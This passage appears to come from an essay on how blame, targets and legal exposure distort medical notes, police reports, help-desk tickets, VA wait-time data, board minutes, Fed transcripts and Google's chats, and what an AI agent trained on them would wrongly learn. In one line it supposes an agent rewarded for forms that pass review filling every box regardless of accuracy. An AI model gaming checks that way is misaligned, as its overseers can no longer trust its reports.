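All these authors face some *exposure*, the harm an author can expect from someone with power over them later reading a given record. It depends on how likely such a reader is and what that reader could do. The same person can have high exposure in one record and almost none in another, as Meehan's officers did with their reports and their cards.

Who is likely to read a record also changes over time. Medical Protection's *What makes good clinical records?* advises doctors to assume that patients will read their records at some stage. Notes written before patients had access may well be blunter than later ones. An agent comparing the two periods could mistake a change of readers for a change in how doctors felt about their patients.

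People who want to avoid blame can change what they do as well as what they write. Hastings, Finnikin and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating 'not doing' in primary care*, report that clinicians often worry more about criticism for not doing something than about unnecessary treatment, although both carry risks. Fear of complaints can contribute to tests, prescriptions and referrals that patients don't need, such as sending someone with a mild headache to a neurologist. The record of that referral may be accurate in every detail. An agent that has learned to distrust careful wording will find nothing suspicious in it and will conclude that the practice wants patients with mild headaches to see a neurologist.

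Hastings and colleagues compared 13 sets of British record-keeping guidance for health professionals and found that only four specifically covered how to record a decision not to intervene. A doctor who writes a prescription has something to show for the appointment, but one who spends ten minutes helping a patient decide to wait has to explain why they apparently did nothing. Hastings and colleagues ask whether such guidance could unintentionally push clinicians toward intervening. If it does, an archive will contain more interventions than clinicians would otherwise have made, and few details about the decisions to wait.

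### Short records that work

A short record isn't necessarily evasive, because its readers may know how to interpret it. Heath and Luff (2000), in *Documents and professional practice*, reverse Garfinkel's title with a subtitle about bad organizational reasons for good clinical records. Heath (1982), in *Preserving the consultation*, argues that general practitioners can rely on their record cards because they share practices for writing and understanding them. Much of this is tacit, according to Heath, Luff and Sanchez Svensson (2003), in *Technology and medical practice*. Doctors select what to write down and know how to make sense of what colleagues have selected. They routinely glance at the last entry before a consultation and choose how to begin based on the likely reason for the visit.

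A card that reads "sore throat, penicillin" may be enough for a colleague, who will assume that the doctor looked at the throat and saw nothing unusual, since anything unusual would have been written down.

British practices later introduced computer systems meant to replace the cards with more formal entries, but many doctors kept using the cards as well. Heath and colleagues observe that the cards then no longer served consultations as they once had, because doctors had to read them together with the electronic record. Asking for fuller records can leave the people who use them worse off.

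Garfinkel would accept much of this, since he also thought that clinic staff could easily read their own folders. But the two accounts differ on what an outsider should infer from a gap. If "sore throat, penicillin" is shorthand, the agent should assume the examination was normal. If the doctor was being protective, the agent should question whether there was an examination at all. A few hundred cards might show which explanation fits, though a single card can't. Doctors using shorthand should leave out the same things whether or not they have anything to fear, while doctors protecting themselves should leave things out more often as the risk to them rises. Difficult cases also tend to get longer notes, so it is better to compare which facts are missing than how much each doctor wrote.

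### Records that are part of the event

Raffel raises a different objection, to the whole idea of comparing a record with what happened. In *Records as Phenomena*, a study of medical records in a large hospital, he argues that sociologists who worry about bias assume that an event is separate from its record. They suppose that the event produces the record and that neither the record nor its author helps produce the event. The observer must be there but make no difference. Raffel thinks this separation needs explaining before anyone complains that a particular record falls short of it.

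The objection is strong for many workplace records. When a manager signs an approval form, the signature is usually the approval itself, not a description of one made elsewhere. Berg and Bowker describe a similar case on a hospital ward, where a peak on the temperature chart leads doctors to order an antibiotic and staff then track its effect on the same chart. An agent will learn more from such records by asking what people did because of them than by asking whether they were accurate.

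But the objection does not help with the copied blood pressure. The patient had a blood pressure that morning, and nobody measured it. If it had fallen overnight, the doctor reading the chart would not have known.

### What an outside reader lacks

Garfinkel's list of what a clinician has to know to read a folder properly includes the people the folder is about, the people who wrote in it, how the clinic actually runs, the history staff and patients share, and the accepted ways of reading such a folder. His research assistants lacked much of this knowledge, and an agent arriving from outside will too.

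A clinician reading a folder relies partly on typical cases, such as what a doctor usually means by a phrase or how a referral usually goes. A language model that has read a great many medical notes may also be good at this, but it will probably do worse with the particular people and events at one clinic, because much of what staff know about them never gets into the archive. The officers Meehan studied interpreted written reports with the help of stories they told each other about local people and places. Ngin found in *Recordkeeping Practices of Nurses in Hospitals* that nurses keep some records for administration and others for their clinical work. They find the clinical ones more useful, but most of those never become part of the patient's official record.

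A reader without this background may judge a record by how convincing it seems, which is a poor test. According to Trace, Malcolm Coulthard studied police records of interviews with suspects and found that some written from memory looked more like a linguist's verbatim transcript than the supposedly verbatim records made at the time. Officers composing speech paid more attention to its form and added interruptions and gestures. An agent that gave extra weight to natural, detailed dialogue would trust the wrong interviews.

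### Five questions about a record

Before learning from a record, an agent can try to answer these questions:

1. Who wrote it, and what was their job?
2. Who could punish them over it?
3. When did they write it, and what did they know by then?
4. Who else signed or approved it?
5. What else could they safely have written?

Barnes, whose own conduct was in doubt, wrote the report that the sergeant sent back. Anyone handling a brutality complaint might have been able to punish him. He wrote the report at the station, after he knew how the incident had ended. The sergeant approved it only after telling Barnes what to change, so his approval isn't independent confirmation. Approval is stronger evidence when it comes from someone who would have gained by finding a mistake.

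Barnes could not safely have written that the kick came after the patrol wagon, so he had reason to write "before" whatever the true order was. His report is therefore almost worthless as evidence of that order. It may still be good evidence of the date and the names of those present, since he had no obvious reason to misstate them. The two rewrites, if the agent can find them, are also good evidence that officers at this station expected trouble over violence at the wagon. An agent can learn quite a lot from a protective record about what an organization punishes, even when the record is useless as evidence on the point where its author needed protection.

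By the same reasoning, an entry that exposes its author to blame deserves extra weight. If the caretaker writes that he did not reach the steps until nine, he probably didn't, because the usual entry would have been much safer for him.

The author, date and signature are often stored with the record. Timing takes more care, since people can fill in an entry hours after the event. Medical Protection tells doctors to date, time and sign retrospective entries and to explain why they are writing them late. Its standard also forbids blank spaces between entries, where somebody could add a later note. In an office without such rules, an agent can compare the time an author gives with the time the system saved the entry, if it has both.

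To work out who could punish the author, the agent usually has to read other documents, such as organization charts and complaints procedures. It can learn what the author could safely have written by looking at what people in the same position never write. If five thousand entries by caretakers at a group of schools include no missed inspection of the steps, then either the caretakers very rarely miss one or they don't feel able to admit it.

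These questions can also make an agent too suspicious. An agent that treated every careful sentence as a sign of guilt would do worse than one that believed everything. High exposure makes a record weaker evidence, but the caretaker's line is still true on most mornings.

### Six distortions and where they lead

Exposure and convenience distort records in several recurring ways. The table describes an imaginary school whose staff worry more about falls than the caretaker has so far.

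| Distortion | At the school | What a learner may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Nobody logs a parent who slips but is unhurt | Falls are rare, and the school doesn't mind near misses |
| Softened wording | Ice becomes "some surface moisture" | The danger was slight and needed little response |
| Convenient category | A fall on ice goes down as "unsuitable footwear" | The school should do something about shoes |
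| Adjusted timing | The caretaker grits the steps after a fall and logs it as 7:40 | Staff act promptly, but grit does not prevent falls |
| Ritual completeness | The log has an entry for every morning, including the holidays | Inspections never lapse, and a full log is the aim |
| Reasons supplied afterwards | The school runs out of grit and later explains that grit damages the stone | The school puts its stonework ahead of safety |

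Omission is the hardest of these to detect from the archive alone, because it leaves no odd phrase or impossible date for the agent to notice. Softened wording at least leaves a phrase to examine. Trace opens with the arrest report on Rodney King, the motorist whose beating by Los Angeles police a bystander filmed in 1991. In the report, officers strike King "to incapacitate him" and then subdue him with the "swarm technique". A reader who hadn't seen the film could take this for fairly orderly police work.

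People also choose convenient categories when they have nothing to hide. Ann Fagot-Largeault's research on French death certificates, cited by Berg and Bowker, describes how the coders who classified causes of death had favorite codes. Their habits led to an apparent epidemic of one blood-clotting disorder in the 1970s, which would have misled a health agency that set its priorities from those figures.

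Ritual completeness can have a sensible origin. Raffel found that hospital administrators cared more about whether records were complete than whether they were accurate, but he denies that they had lost sight of their purpose. An administrator who was not at the bedside can easily see whether a note is there but cannot easily judge whether it is right. An AI developer who rewards an agent for forms that pass review is in much the same position, and may get an agent that fills in every box whether or not the entries are accurate.

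Reasons supplied after a decision are especially dangerous for value learning, because a stated reason looks like a direct explanation of what the organization wanted. Edwin Lemert's research on American juvenile courts, as Trace describes it, found that the contents of a file often had little visible connection to the recommendation that closed the case. Community pressure explained some of the mismatch. Probation officers might then write the report to justify the outcome, or file an amended petition with "new facts" that fit it better. An agent trained on these files would learn principles of juvenile justice that had played no part in the decisions.

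More records of the same kind won't average out these errors if the people who wrote them all feared the same readers. The errors can also make things look worse than they were. The table assumes staff who fear blame for falls, but a parole officer who wants to be rid of a troublesome parolee has a reason to write down every late arrival, even though he would overlook the same lateness in anyone else. An agent comparing the officer's files could easily mistake that parolee for the most dangerous person on the officer's list.

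## Reading tickets and case logs

On a Monday at 9:05, a payroll clerk tells the help desk that payslips won't print. A technician opens a ticket and chooses a category and a priority from menus. The priority sets the deadline, here eight working hours. The system times the work until somebody closes the ticket. To close it, they enter a resolution code, which classifies how the problem ended, and they may add a few lines of notes.

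The fields in tickets and case logs are uniform, dated and plentiful, so they are attractive for training an agent. But managers also use them to judge the technician, the team and often the whole department, so the people who fill them in have a stake in what they enter. A wrong menu choice is also harder to spot than a softened phrase, because the option reads the same whether or not it is accurate.

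### Deciding whether to open a ticket

An office judged by its number of cases looks better on paper if it opens fewer. Police forces are a well-documented example. Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary (HMIC) examined over 8,000 crime reports made to police in England and Wales in 2012 and 2013. HMIC's *Victims let down by poor crime-recording* puts the share of crimes that forces failed to record at 19%, or more than 800,000 a year. The share was higher for serious offenses, at 26% for sexual offenses and 33% for violent ones, according to the trade magazine Public Sector Executive.

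The Week's *Police not recording one in five crimes, claims watchdog* reports that James Patrick, a London police officer, had claimed that everyone in the police knew about the massaging of crime figures. But HMIC also blamed poor knowledge of the recording rules, missing training and weak supervision, and it stressed that it had inspected the integrity of the data, not of the police. Nobody knows how many officers left crimes out deliberately. Their intent makes little difference to an agent that learns from the logs which calls deserve a crime record. It would learn that about a third of violent crimes don't deserve one, and would apply that to new calls.

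Some tickets are missing for more ordinary reasons. *Evolving with Notes* (Orlikowski, 1995) quotes a support manager at a software company who estimated that staff never entered half of all calls in the old tracking system, which was slow and awkward to use.

### Category and priority

A ticket's category determines which team gets the work and often which target it counts toward. The priority sets the deadline, so a technician who rates the payslip problem "medium" instead of "high" may get three days to fix it instead of eight hours. An agent that reads enough of these ratings could conclude that payroll problems can wait.

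*Caring for the patient, caring for the record* (Swinglehurst and Greenhalgh, 2015) draws on 187 hours of observation at two British general practices in 2007 and 2008, where administrators and doctors turned notes and letters into standard diagnostic codes. About 30% of a practice's income came from a national scheme that paid practices for meeting targets. Software searched the codes every day for patients who counted toward a target. At one practice it flagged more than 200 people as severely mentally ill and due for a review, because their records contained codes for recurrent or endogenous depression. A doctor began editing these records by hand so the practice would not lose money over the missing reviews.

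He had a good clinical argument, since the target covered only severe and lasting conditions such as psychosis. The edits may well have made the records more accurate. But an agent comparing the codes before and after could conclude that 200 people had recovered, or that this practice didn't consider recurrent depression worth coding.

Smaller pressures affected the codes too. Another doctor left an elderly man's osteoarthritis off his list of coded problems because he had "a lot of diagnoses already", and long lists cluttered the screen. The administrators preferred thorough summaries, so when the doctors told them to include only significant problems, they relabeled many minor problems as "significant". They also persuaded the doctors that chickenpox was significant because it can matter in pregnancy. Someone who took the label as a priority rating would overestimate how much the practice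 worried about past chickenpox.

When doctors began helping with the summaries, the administrators thought the results were too thin. They gave these summaries a different code, mainly to protect themselves if anyone asked questions. Their colleagues understood the code to mean that a doctor had done the work, but to anyone outside the practice it looks like just another kind of summary. Swinglehurst and Greenhalgh don't claim that other practices code in the same way. They also describe these staff as conscientious, so codes can be hard to interpret even where people take great care over them.

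### Starting the clock late

Somebody often decides which event a recorded time is measured from, so times can be manipulated too, though they seem harder to manipulate than categories. In 2014 a whistleblower alleged that 40 veterans had died waiting for appointments at the Phoenix hospital system of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014) reports that inspectors examined the records of 3,409 patients and identified 28 clinically significant delays in care. Six of the 28 patients had died, though the inspectors could not conclude that poor or late care had caused the deaths.

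The VA wanted patients to get appointments within 14 days. For established patients, it measured the wait from a "desired date", which policy defined as the day the patient wanted, regardless of what was available. The inspectors asked 40 schedulers and supervisors in primary care how they chose this date. Ten used the patient's preference, and the other 30 based it on when the doctor was free. A scheduler would find an open slot, ask whether it suited the patient, and then enter that day as the desired date, which made the recorded wait zero. According to the hospital's data, 66% of established patients' primary care appointments in the 2013 fiscal year involved no wait.

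Supervisors also told schedulers to review a list of appointments with waits over 14 days. Of 34 staff who knew about the list, 11 said they had "fixed" appointments or had been instructed to. Fixing an appointment meant rebooking the patient for the same day and time, but with a later desired date.

A new patient's recorded wait began when a clerk created the appointment or added the patient to the electronic waiting list. Many clerks printed out requests instead, and some kept the printouts in their desks for weeks. One clerk had about 200. An earlier report, the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths* (2014), compares the official figures with the inspectors' own for 226 new patients. The official average wait for a first primary care appointment was 24 days. The inspectors put it at 115 days, although at least a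 quarter of these patients had received some other care there, such as in the emergency department. Another 1,700 veterans were waiting but weren't on the official list, so the data did not include their waits.

Pay depended partly on these numbers. The hospital's director claimed that half of new patients got an appointment within 14 days, but the inspectors estimated 16% for the month she based this on. She received a 1.5% raise and an $8,495 award, and the VA later took back both. Doctors' performance pay depended partly on how soon they had a free appointment. One scheduler said that nurses and doctors had told clerks to cancel patients' appointments to keep slots open.

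An agent that took over one of these scheduling desks would learn to record whatever slot was free as the one the patient wanted. It might also infer that the hospital had plenty of doctors, since hardly anyone seemed to wait. In the data, any remaining delay looks like the patient's choice. In 2007, when inspectors found unexplained differences in waiting times, VA health officials attributed them to patient preference but considered it unreasonable to expect schedulers to record those preferences.

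### Pausing the clock and passing the ticket on

Many help desks let technicians stop the clock on a ticket while they wait for a user to reply. At 4:45 on Monday, the technician could email the payroll clerk to ask whether the fault is still happening, and set the ticket to "waiting for user". The clerk would then appear to be causing the delay.

Volvo's IT division in Belgium suspected that staff were abusing the "wait user" status to hide slow work, and it supplied its logs for an analysis competition to find out (van Dongen, Weber and colleagues, *Business Process Intelligence Challenge 2013*). One of the twelve entries, *Process Mining in Information Technology Incident Management* by Bautista, Akbar and colleagues, analyzed 7,554 incidents, nearly all resolved in May 2012. Incidents that used the status lasted seven times as long as the others, but the paused time accounted for at most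 a fifth of the difference. Much of the rest likely arose because hard problems take longer and also require more questions to users. Bautista and colleagues identified teams with unusually long pauses but said they could not separate abuse from legitimate use. The competition's jury similarly warned that a team that looks slow may just get the harder cases.

A team can also get a ticket out of its queue by transferring it. Bautista and colleagues counted 3,173 occasions when a ticket came back to a team that had already worked on it, and seven teams accounted for 43% of them. Some of the returns were probably necessary, but an agent trained on the log could learn that passing a ticket on, or asking the user one more question, is normal when a deadline is close.

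Not every desk has this problem. At the company Orlikowski studied, managers wanted junior staff to hand difficult calls to senior partners, but many junior staff kept the calls because they wanted to learn or didn't want to burden a colleague. In *Making the right moves*, Pentland looked for a "social grammar" of software support hot lines. An agent needs something similar, because a technician who transfers a call can be dodging work at one desk but following instructions at another.

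### Closing the ticket

Technicians who are judged on how many tickets they close, and how fast, have a reason to close tickets before the user has confirmed the fix and to split one problem into several tickets. If payslips, invoices and letters all stop printing after the same software update, a technician who opens three tickets gets credit for three closures. An agent that learned from these tickets would treat each symptom separately and never look for the update.

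The resolution code on a ticket assigns responsibility. When a payroll clerk reports a problem after a software update, the code "user error" shields whoever installed the update from blame. Choosing "other" saves the technician a search through a long menu. An agent that reads these codes as diagnoses will recommend training for the clerk, and it may treat "other" as a common type of fault with its own cause.

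Police forces had a code with much greater consequences, "no-crime", which they could use to cancel a recorded crime. HMIC reviewed 3,246 of these decisions and found 664 of them wrong, according to Public Sector Executive. The wrongly cancelled crimes included over 200 rapes and more than 250 violent crimes. In 800 cases the inspectors found no evidence that anyone had told the victim, the person most likely to object. An agent would learn from files like these to dismiss well-founded complaints.

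Closing a case can also be a way to get rid of old work. The VA Office of Inspector General found that one facility had deleted referrals more than 90 days old without adequate review by clinical staff. An agent could infer from this a norm that a request no longer needs an answer once it has waited long enough.

### Writing the notes

An agent can find reasoning in the notes that the menus leave out, but managers read the notes too. Orlikowski conducted 37 interviews at the software company in 1994, two years after its support desk began using a system that logged every step of a call. Managers had started to judge staff partly on how well they documented their work. One specialist described being "very guarded" about what went into the database. Another valued the log for "CYA", or covering yourself, because customers sometimes claimed that nobody had called them back. A few specialists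 worried that managers would judge them purely on volume or speed.

But most of the specialists accepted the monitoring, and one called the database "my brag record". They also had a good reason to write useful notes, since they searched the database for solutions every day. One specialist found an old ticket with exactly the error message she was looking for, and was annoyed by its unhelpful notes until she saw that she had written them.

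Experienced specialists looked for a fix that had worked in several tickets, preferred fixes that customers had confirmed, and learned from the ID codes which colleagues to trust. Newer staff were less careful. One specialist said people would give a customer four possible fixes from the database and hope the customer didn't call back. If the customer never does, the ticket looks like a success. An agent that counts silence as confirmation will keep recommending all four fixes, including any that never worked.

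### Why more tickets do not cancel the bias

A developer with a million tickets might reply that none of this matters much, because the quirks of individual technicians will cancel out. For random mistakes, this is right. Suppose that for each ticket

recorded wait = true wait + *b* + *e*

where *e* is a random slip, as likely to make the wait too long as too short, and *b* is an error that everyone makes in the same direction. When the developer averages *n* tickets, the slips mostly cancel, and what remains of them has a typical size of σ/√*n*, where σ is the typical size of one slip. But every ticket contains *b*, so the average contains all of it, however large *n* gets.

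In the Phoenix sample, *b* was about −91 days (24 minus 115). If a typical slip were 30 days, the random error in the average would be about 2 days for 226 appointments and 0.2 days for 22,600. With more data, the developer would become extremely confident that patients waited about 24 days.

When the same pressure affects everyone who writes tickets, collecting more of them eventually stops improving the estimate much, even if the pressure affects some people more than others. Suppose the errors in any two tickets have a correlation of ρ because the same managers and targets influence both. Then *n* tickets estimate the average only as precisely as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent tickets would, and that number never exceeds 1/ρ. With a correlation of just 0.05, a million tickets are no better than 20 independent ones.

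Some incentives conflict. Help desk staff who want more colleagues have a reason to log every call, while those who want a short queue have a reason to log few. These effects would cancel out only if they happened to be equally strong. Records can also err in the same direction without anyone cheating. If police officers who are unsure of the rules usually write nothing, their honest mistakes will all reduce the crime figures.

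More data can even make an agent worse. A model that learns to predict what staff will do next learns the most common practice. In Phoenix, 30 schedulers entered the free slot and ten followed the policy, so the model would learn to enter the free slot, and the records that followed the policy would look like noise.

A large archive can reveal patterns that no single ticket shows. One patient getting exactly the day he wanted is unremarkable, but it is suspicious when this happens to two-thirds of the patients at a hospital with long waiting lists. If somebody has also checked a sample of the records against better evidence, a learner can use the sample's error rate to correct the rest.

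### Checks a reader can run

Bunching is usually the easiest sign to find. A reader can plot how many tickets close in each 15-minute interval before and after the deadline. If 20 is typical, but 90 close in the last interval before the deadline and only 5 in the next, the deadline is affecting either the work or the record. It may well be the work, since people try harder when time is short.

Reopened tickets help tell these apart. If a quarter of the 90 are reopened within two weeks, compared with 8% of other tickets in the same category, the technicians probably closed many of them too early. The reader should also count new tickets from the same user about the same equipment, because a desk that is judged on reopened tickets has a reason to open new ones instead.

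If the system keeps a history of changes, a date changed after entry deserves attention when the change made a late case appear to meet its target. The VA inspectors could not fully check for this in Phoenix because some of the scheduling system's audit controls were switched off.

A reader should also list the dates when targets changed and compare how often staff used each code before and after. A surge in one code may have a real cause, but a matching fall in a related code suggests that staff are renaming the same problems. If "software fault" drops by 300 tickets a month and "user error" rises by 290 when a target changes, staff are probably recording as user errors many problems they used to record as software faults.

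A score can get worse because the work has improved. The share of new patients in Phoenix who got an appointment within 14 days of booking fell from 50% to 35%. In an email that the VA Office of Inspector General reproduces, a Dr. Burke attributed the drop to clerks becoming more efficient at taking people off the waiting list. He thought they had previously been booking only about a month ahead, which left later slots empty and made the waits look short. He had asked whether the clerks had instructions not to book beyond 14 days and was told they did not. His best guess was therefore poor management, though deliberate gaming could also have produced the earlier 50%.

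## Reading minutes, email and chat

A technician can usually fill in a ticket alone, but several people handle the minutes, the official record of a meeting. The people described in the minutes approve the final text.

Suppose the school's board meets in January, after another parent has slipped. One member wants heating cables under the front steps, but the treasurer thinks they cost too much. The head teacher mentions that the caretaker sometimes inspects the steps from his window. After forty minutes, the first member gives up on the cables, and the treasurer agrees to support a new minibus in return. The secretary's draft covers most of this. The school's lawyer removes the remark about the window, which would help anyone who sued, and adds that the board had a written safety report. At its next meeting, the board approves two sentences: "The board considered a report on winter safety.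 After full discussion, it agreed to continue daily inspections."

Both sentences are true, but they leave out the disagreement, the bargain and the cables. They include a report and a "full discussion", which would help the board show a court that it had taken proper care. The treasurer wanted to save money, one member wanted cables and settled for a minibus, and the head teacher doubted that the inspections always took place. From these minutes alone, an agent could easily conclude that the whole board wanted daily inspections and thought they were enough. If somebody later asks the agent how to make the steps safer, it won't know that the board discussed cables.

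The board's unanimous approval of the minutes adds little evidence, because every member had a reason to prefer the short version. Even full minutes can mislead when a majority accepts each reason for a proposal but rejects the proposal itself, as the insurer's managers did. There are also honest reasons to keep minutes short. The caretaker only needs to know what the board decided, and members may speak more freely if they won't be quoted. Researchers have been able to test that last claim at the US Federal Reserve, which kept word-for-word records of private meetings without telling most of the speakers.

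### The Federal Reserve's forgotten transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee sets US interest rates. When every seat is filled, its members are seven governors in Washington and the presidents of the 12 regional Federal Reserve banks. At any meeting, all 19 speak but only 12 vote. From the 1970s, staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes, which were short and left out who had said what. Members believed that staff then erased the tapes.

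*Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) describes how members learned that transcripts of their meetings existed. Staff typed up each tape and filed a copy before recording over it. Most members found out in October 1993, when Congress was pressing the Fed to be more open. The Fed quickly agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later the new ones, five years after each meeting. The chair, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that publication would turn debate into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

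The transcripts show how much disagreement the formal votes leave out. Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, coded 5,570 recommendations that members made aloud at 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. Of these, 22% differed from the committee's decision, while only 7% of formal votes were against it. In May 1998, for example, Cathy Minehan, president of the Boston Fed, argued for tighter policy because she was worried about inflation, then voted to leave the interest rate unchanged (Tsang and Yang 2023, *Agree to Disagree*).

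An agent with only the votes would therefore see about a third of the disagreement. It would also probably misread a vote like Minehan's as a preference for the decision, when it shows only that she was willing to go along with it.

### Fewer objections after 1993

The transcripts also let researchers compare how people spoke when they thought the discussion was private with how they spoke when they knew the transcripts would eventually be public. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) was the first paper to do so. In its model, policymakers want to make the right decision but also want outsiders to think well of them, so they may hold back an objection that could make them look uninformed.

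Meade and Stasavage used Fed meetings from 1989 to 1997, when Greenspan would propose an interest rate, hear everyone's views and then call a vote. They recorded whether each speaker objected aloud to the proposal and, for voting members, whether the vote matched that position. In their own summary, they report that members were less likely to object aloud after 1993, even after adjusting for economic conditions and the Fed's inflation forecasts. In their 2004 working paper, they found the same for opinions about which way rates should move later.

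Swank, Swank and Visser (2007) published counts from the same data, excluding 1993, in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*.

| Voting members | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions given | 325 | 320 |
| Spoken objections to Greenspan's proposal | 48 | 27 |
| Formal votes against | 35 | 13 |
| Spoken objections followed by a vote in favor | 27 | 16 |

Spoken objections fell from 15% of opinions to 8%. But votes against the proposal fell even faster, and the Fed had already been publishing those, so publishing transcripts should not have affected them directly. Something else, such as Greenspan's growing authority, may have reduced disagreement in these years. Meade and Stasavage tested the votes with the same adjustments and found no effect of publication, which supports their reading of the spoken objections. Swank and colleagues also doubt that the job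 had become easier. They counted eight meetings after 1993, compared with five before, where the committee departed from the direction it had signaled at the previous meeting.

Meade and Stasavage also expected fewer members to object aloud and then vote in favor, because the public could now see the switch. They report that their results fit this, but the counts fit it only partly. Such switches became rarer overall, but members who objected were about as likely as before to vote yes (27 of 48 before, 16 of 27 after). Publication seems to have discouraged members from raising objections more than it encouraged them to stand by the ones they raised.

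### Better preparation and more conformity

Hansen and colleagues suspected that publication also had a good effect. People who know that others will judge their work may prepare more carefully for a meeting, which economists call discipline, but they may also try to fit in, which is conformity. To separate the two effects, Hansen and colleagues split each meeting into the discussion of the economy, which members prepare for, and the discussion of policy, where they have to respond to the chair's proposal.

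They counted words, statements, questions and numbers. They also used a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each speech belongs to each group. In the policy discussion after 1993, members read out longer speeches and answered each other less. The average member spoke 30% more words but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions.

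A simple before-and-after comparison has several weaknesses. The economy changed in these years, and the Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed some short interruptions. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newer members with veterans at the same meetings. A newcomer's reputation is less settled, so a newcomer should react more strongly to publication. Their equation is

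*y*ᵢₜ = αᵢ + δₜ + η·*E*ᵢₜ + φ·(*T*ₜ × *E*ᵢₜ) + εᵢₜ

Here *y*ᵢₜ is a measure such as how many numbers member *i* used at meeting *t*. αᵢ covers the member's usual habits, δₜ covers anything that affected everyone at that meeting, such as a recession, and εᵢₜ is the unexplained remainder. *E*ᵢₜ is the member's years of experience in the Federal Reserve system, and *T*ₜ is 1 after October 1993 and 0 before. So φ measures how much the effect of each year of experience changed once members expected publication. For numbers in the economic discussion, φ was −0.21. Compared with a veteran who had 20 more years in the system, a newcomer therefore added about four numbers per meeting, about half the average member's earlier count.

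The table gives this extra change among newcomers for several measures, as a percentage of the earlier average.

| Measure | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers used | +48% | +78% |
| Statements made | No clear change | −34% |
| Questions asked | No clear change | −52% |
| Range of topics | Wider | Narrower |

Newcomers apparently prepared more and brought new subjects to the economic discussion, then said less and took fewer risks once Greenspan had proposed a rate. The topic model also suggests that they became about 3.5% more likely not to voice dissent from his proposal. This result is less secure than the others because it lost statistical significance when Hansen and colleagues used 70 topics instead of 40. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990 and found no consistent pattern of this kind.

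To find out whether discipline or conformity had the stronger effect, Hansen and colleagues measured influence by whether colleagues later took up a member's topics, giving more weight to influential colleagues. Newcomers gained influence after 1993, including over Greenspan. The researchers conclude that discipline mattered at least as much as conformity, but they do not claim that monetary policy improved. Their measure is limited because it would count Greenspan as influenced even if he brought up a newcomer's topic to dismiss it.

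Iaryczower and colleagues ask more directly whether members gave better advice. In their model, each member has private information, a leaning toward higher or lower rates, and some concern for reputation. They use the 1993 change to separate members' leanings from their concern for reputation. They estimate that publication made members more likely to recommend the right policy in recessions and less likely in booms, and that advice improved overall if both kinds of mistake count equally. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, such as that some members are experts who always know the true state of the economy.

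In their account, the gain came mainly from members suppressing their own leanings to look competent and unbiased. This may be good for the country, but it could make the transcripts after 1993 a worse guide to what each member wanted, even if they are a better guide to sensible policy. An agent that read the transcripts from before and after 1993 as equally candid would conclude that the members had grown more moderate.

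### Discussions before the meeting

Greenspan also predicted that publication would push members to settle their positions one on one before they met. Swank and colleagues quote Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, who recalled that Greenspan at first visited the governors privately before meetings and later used their Monday meeting. Meyer found "a much truer give-and-take" there than at the full committee the next day.

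The regional presidents did not attend the Monday meetings. If discussion had moved to those meetings, spoken objections at the full committee should have fallen more among governors than among presidents. They did, from 17 to 5 among governors and from 31 to 22 among presidents. But Meyer joined after 1993, so he could not say from experience whether private discussion had been rarer before. Iaryczower and colleagues estimate that the typical governor cares more about reputation than the typical president, which could produce the same pattern without any change in the Monday meetings. The meetings also can't account for everything, because Hansen and colleagues' main results became stronger when they dropped every governor except the chair from their data.

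If the minutes of a company's board show agreement on everything in ten minutes, the directors may share an aim, or they may have argued over dinner the night before. An agent reading the minutes could better judge which if it knew whether some of the directors had also met as a smaller committee that week.

The Fed's members changed how they spoke even though nobody outside would read their words for five years. A manager who can search last week's chat can read an employee's words much sooner. But few employees expect historians and financial markets to study what they write, so the effect may not be the same size in an ordinary office.

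### Lawyers and disappearing chats at Google

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant records from the other, a process called discovery. Employees who know this may write email and chat with a future opponent in mind, even though these messages seem more candid than minutes because nobody has to approve them. The company can generally withhold privileged messages, which are those written to get or give confidential legal advice.

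The antitrust cases against Google contain unusually detailed evidence of how a large company dealt with this. *Revisiting Litigation Alleging Google Discovery Violations* (Edelman, 2025), a critical account, describes a 2008 memo by Kent Walker, then Google's general counsel. Walker warned employees against writing down frank ideas that opponents might use in litigation, and announced that Google would keep certain chats for a shorter time.

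According to a US Justice Department court filing, Google generally kept chats for between 30 days and 18 months when "history" was on, and deleted them after 24 hours when it was off. History was off by default for many chats, including all those between two people. The department alleged that Google kept deleting these chats until February 2023, years after it had reason to expect the lawsuit.

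Employees understood what the setting was for. 404 Media's *Here's 22 Examples of Google Employees Trying to Avoid Creating Evidence* reproduces an exchange in which one employee asks to turn history on "for memory purposes". A colleague refuses because the subject is legally sensitive and "when history is on, it's discoverable".

Three federal judges criticized these practices, with different consequences:

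- James Donato, in a case that the games company Epic brought over Google's app store, sanctioned Google for deleting chats. He allowed the jury to infer that the missing messages would have hurt Google's case. According to Winston & Strawn's *Aldo Badini Discusses Google Antitrust Ruling with Law360*, he also called its use of privilege labels "a frankly astonishing abuse".
- Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally monopolized online search. He expressed surprise at how far Google went "to avoid creating a paper trail", in a passage that Edelman quotes, but declined to impose sanctions over the chats.
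- Leonie Brinkema, who ruled against Google over advertising technology in April 2025, found a "systematic disregard of the evidentiary rules" on preserving evidence. She wrote that this and the misuse of privilege "may well be sanctionable", but she did not need to decide, because the evidence that survived was enough to establish liability.

Google argued that automatic deletion was "reasonable", according to a reply by the Justice Department, its opponent in the case. After Mehta's ruling, the business news site PYMNTS reported that Google denied mishandling evidence, planned to appeal, and had changed its chat policy in 2023 to preserve more messages.

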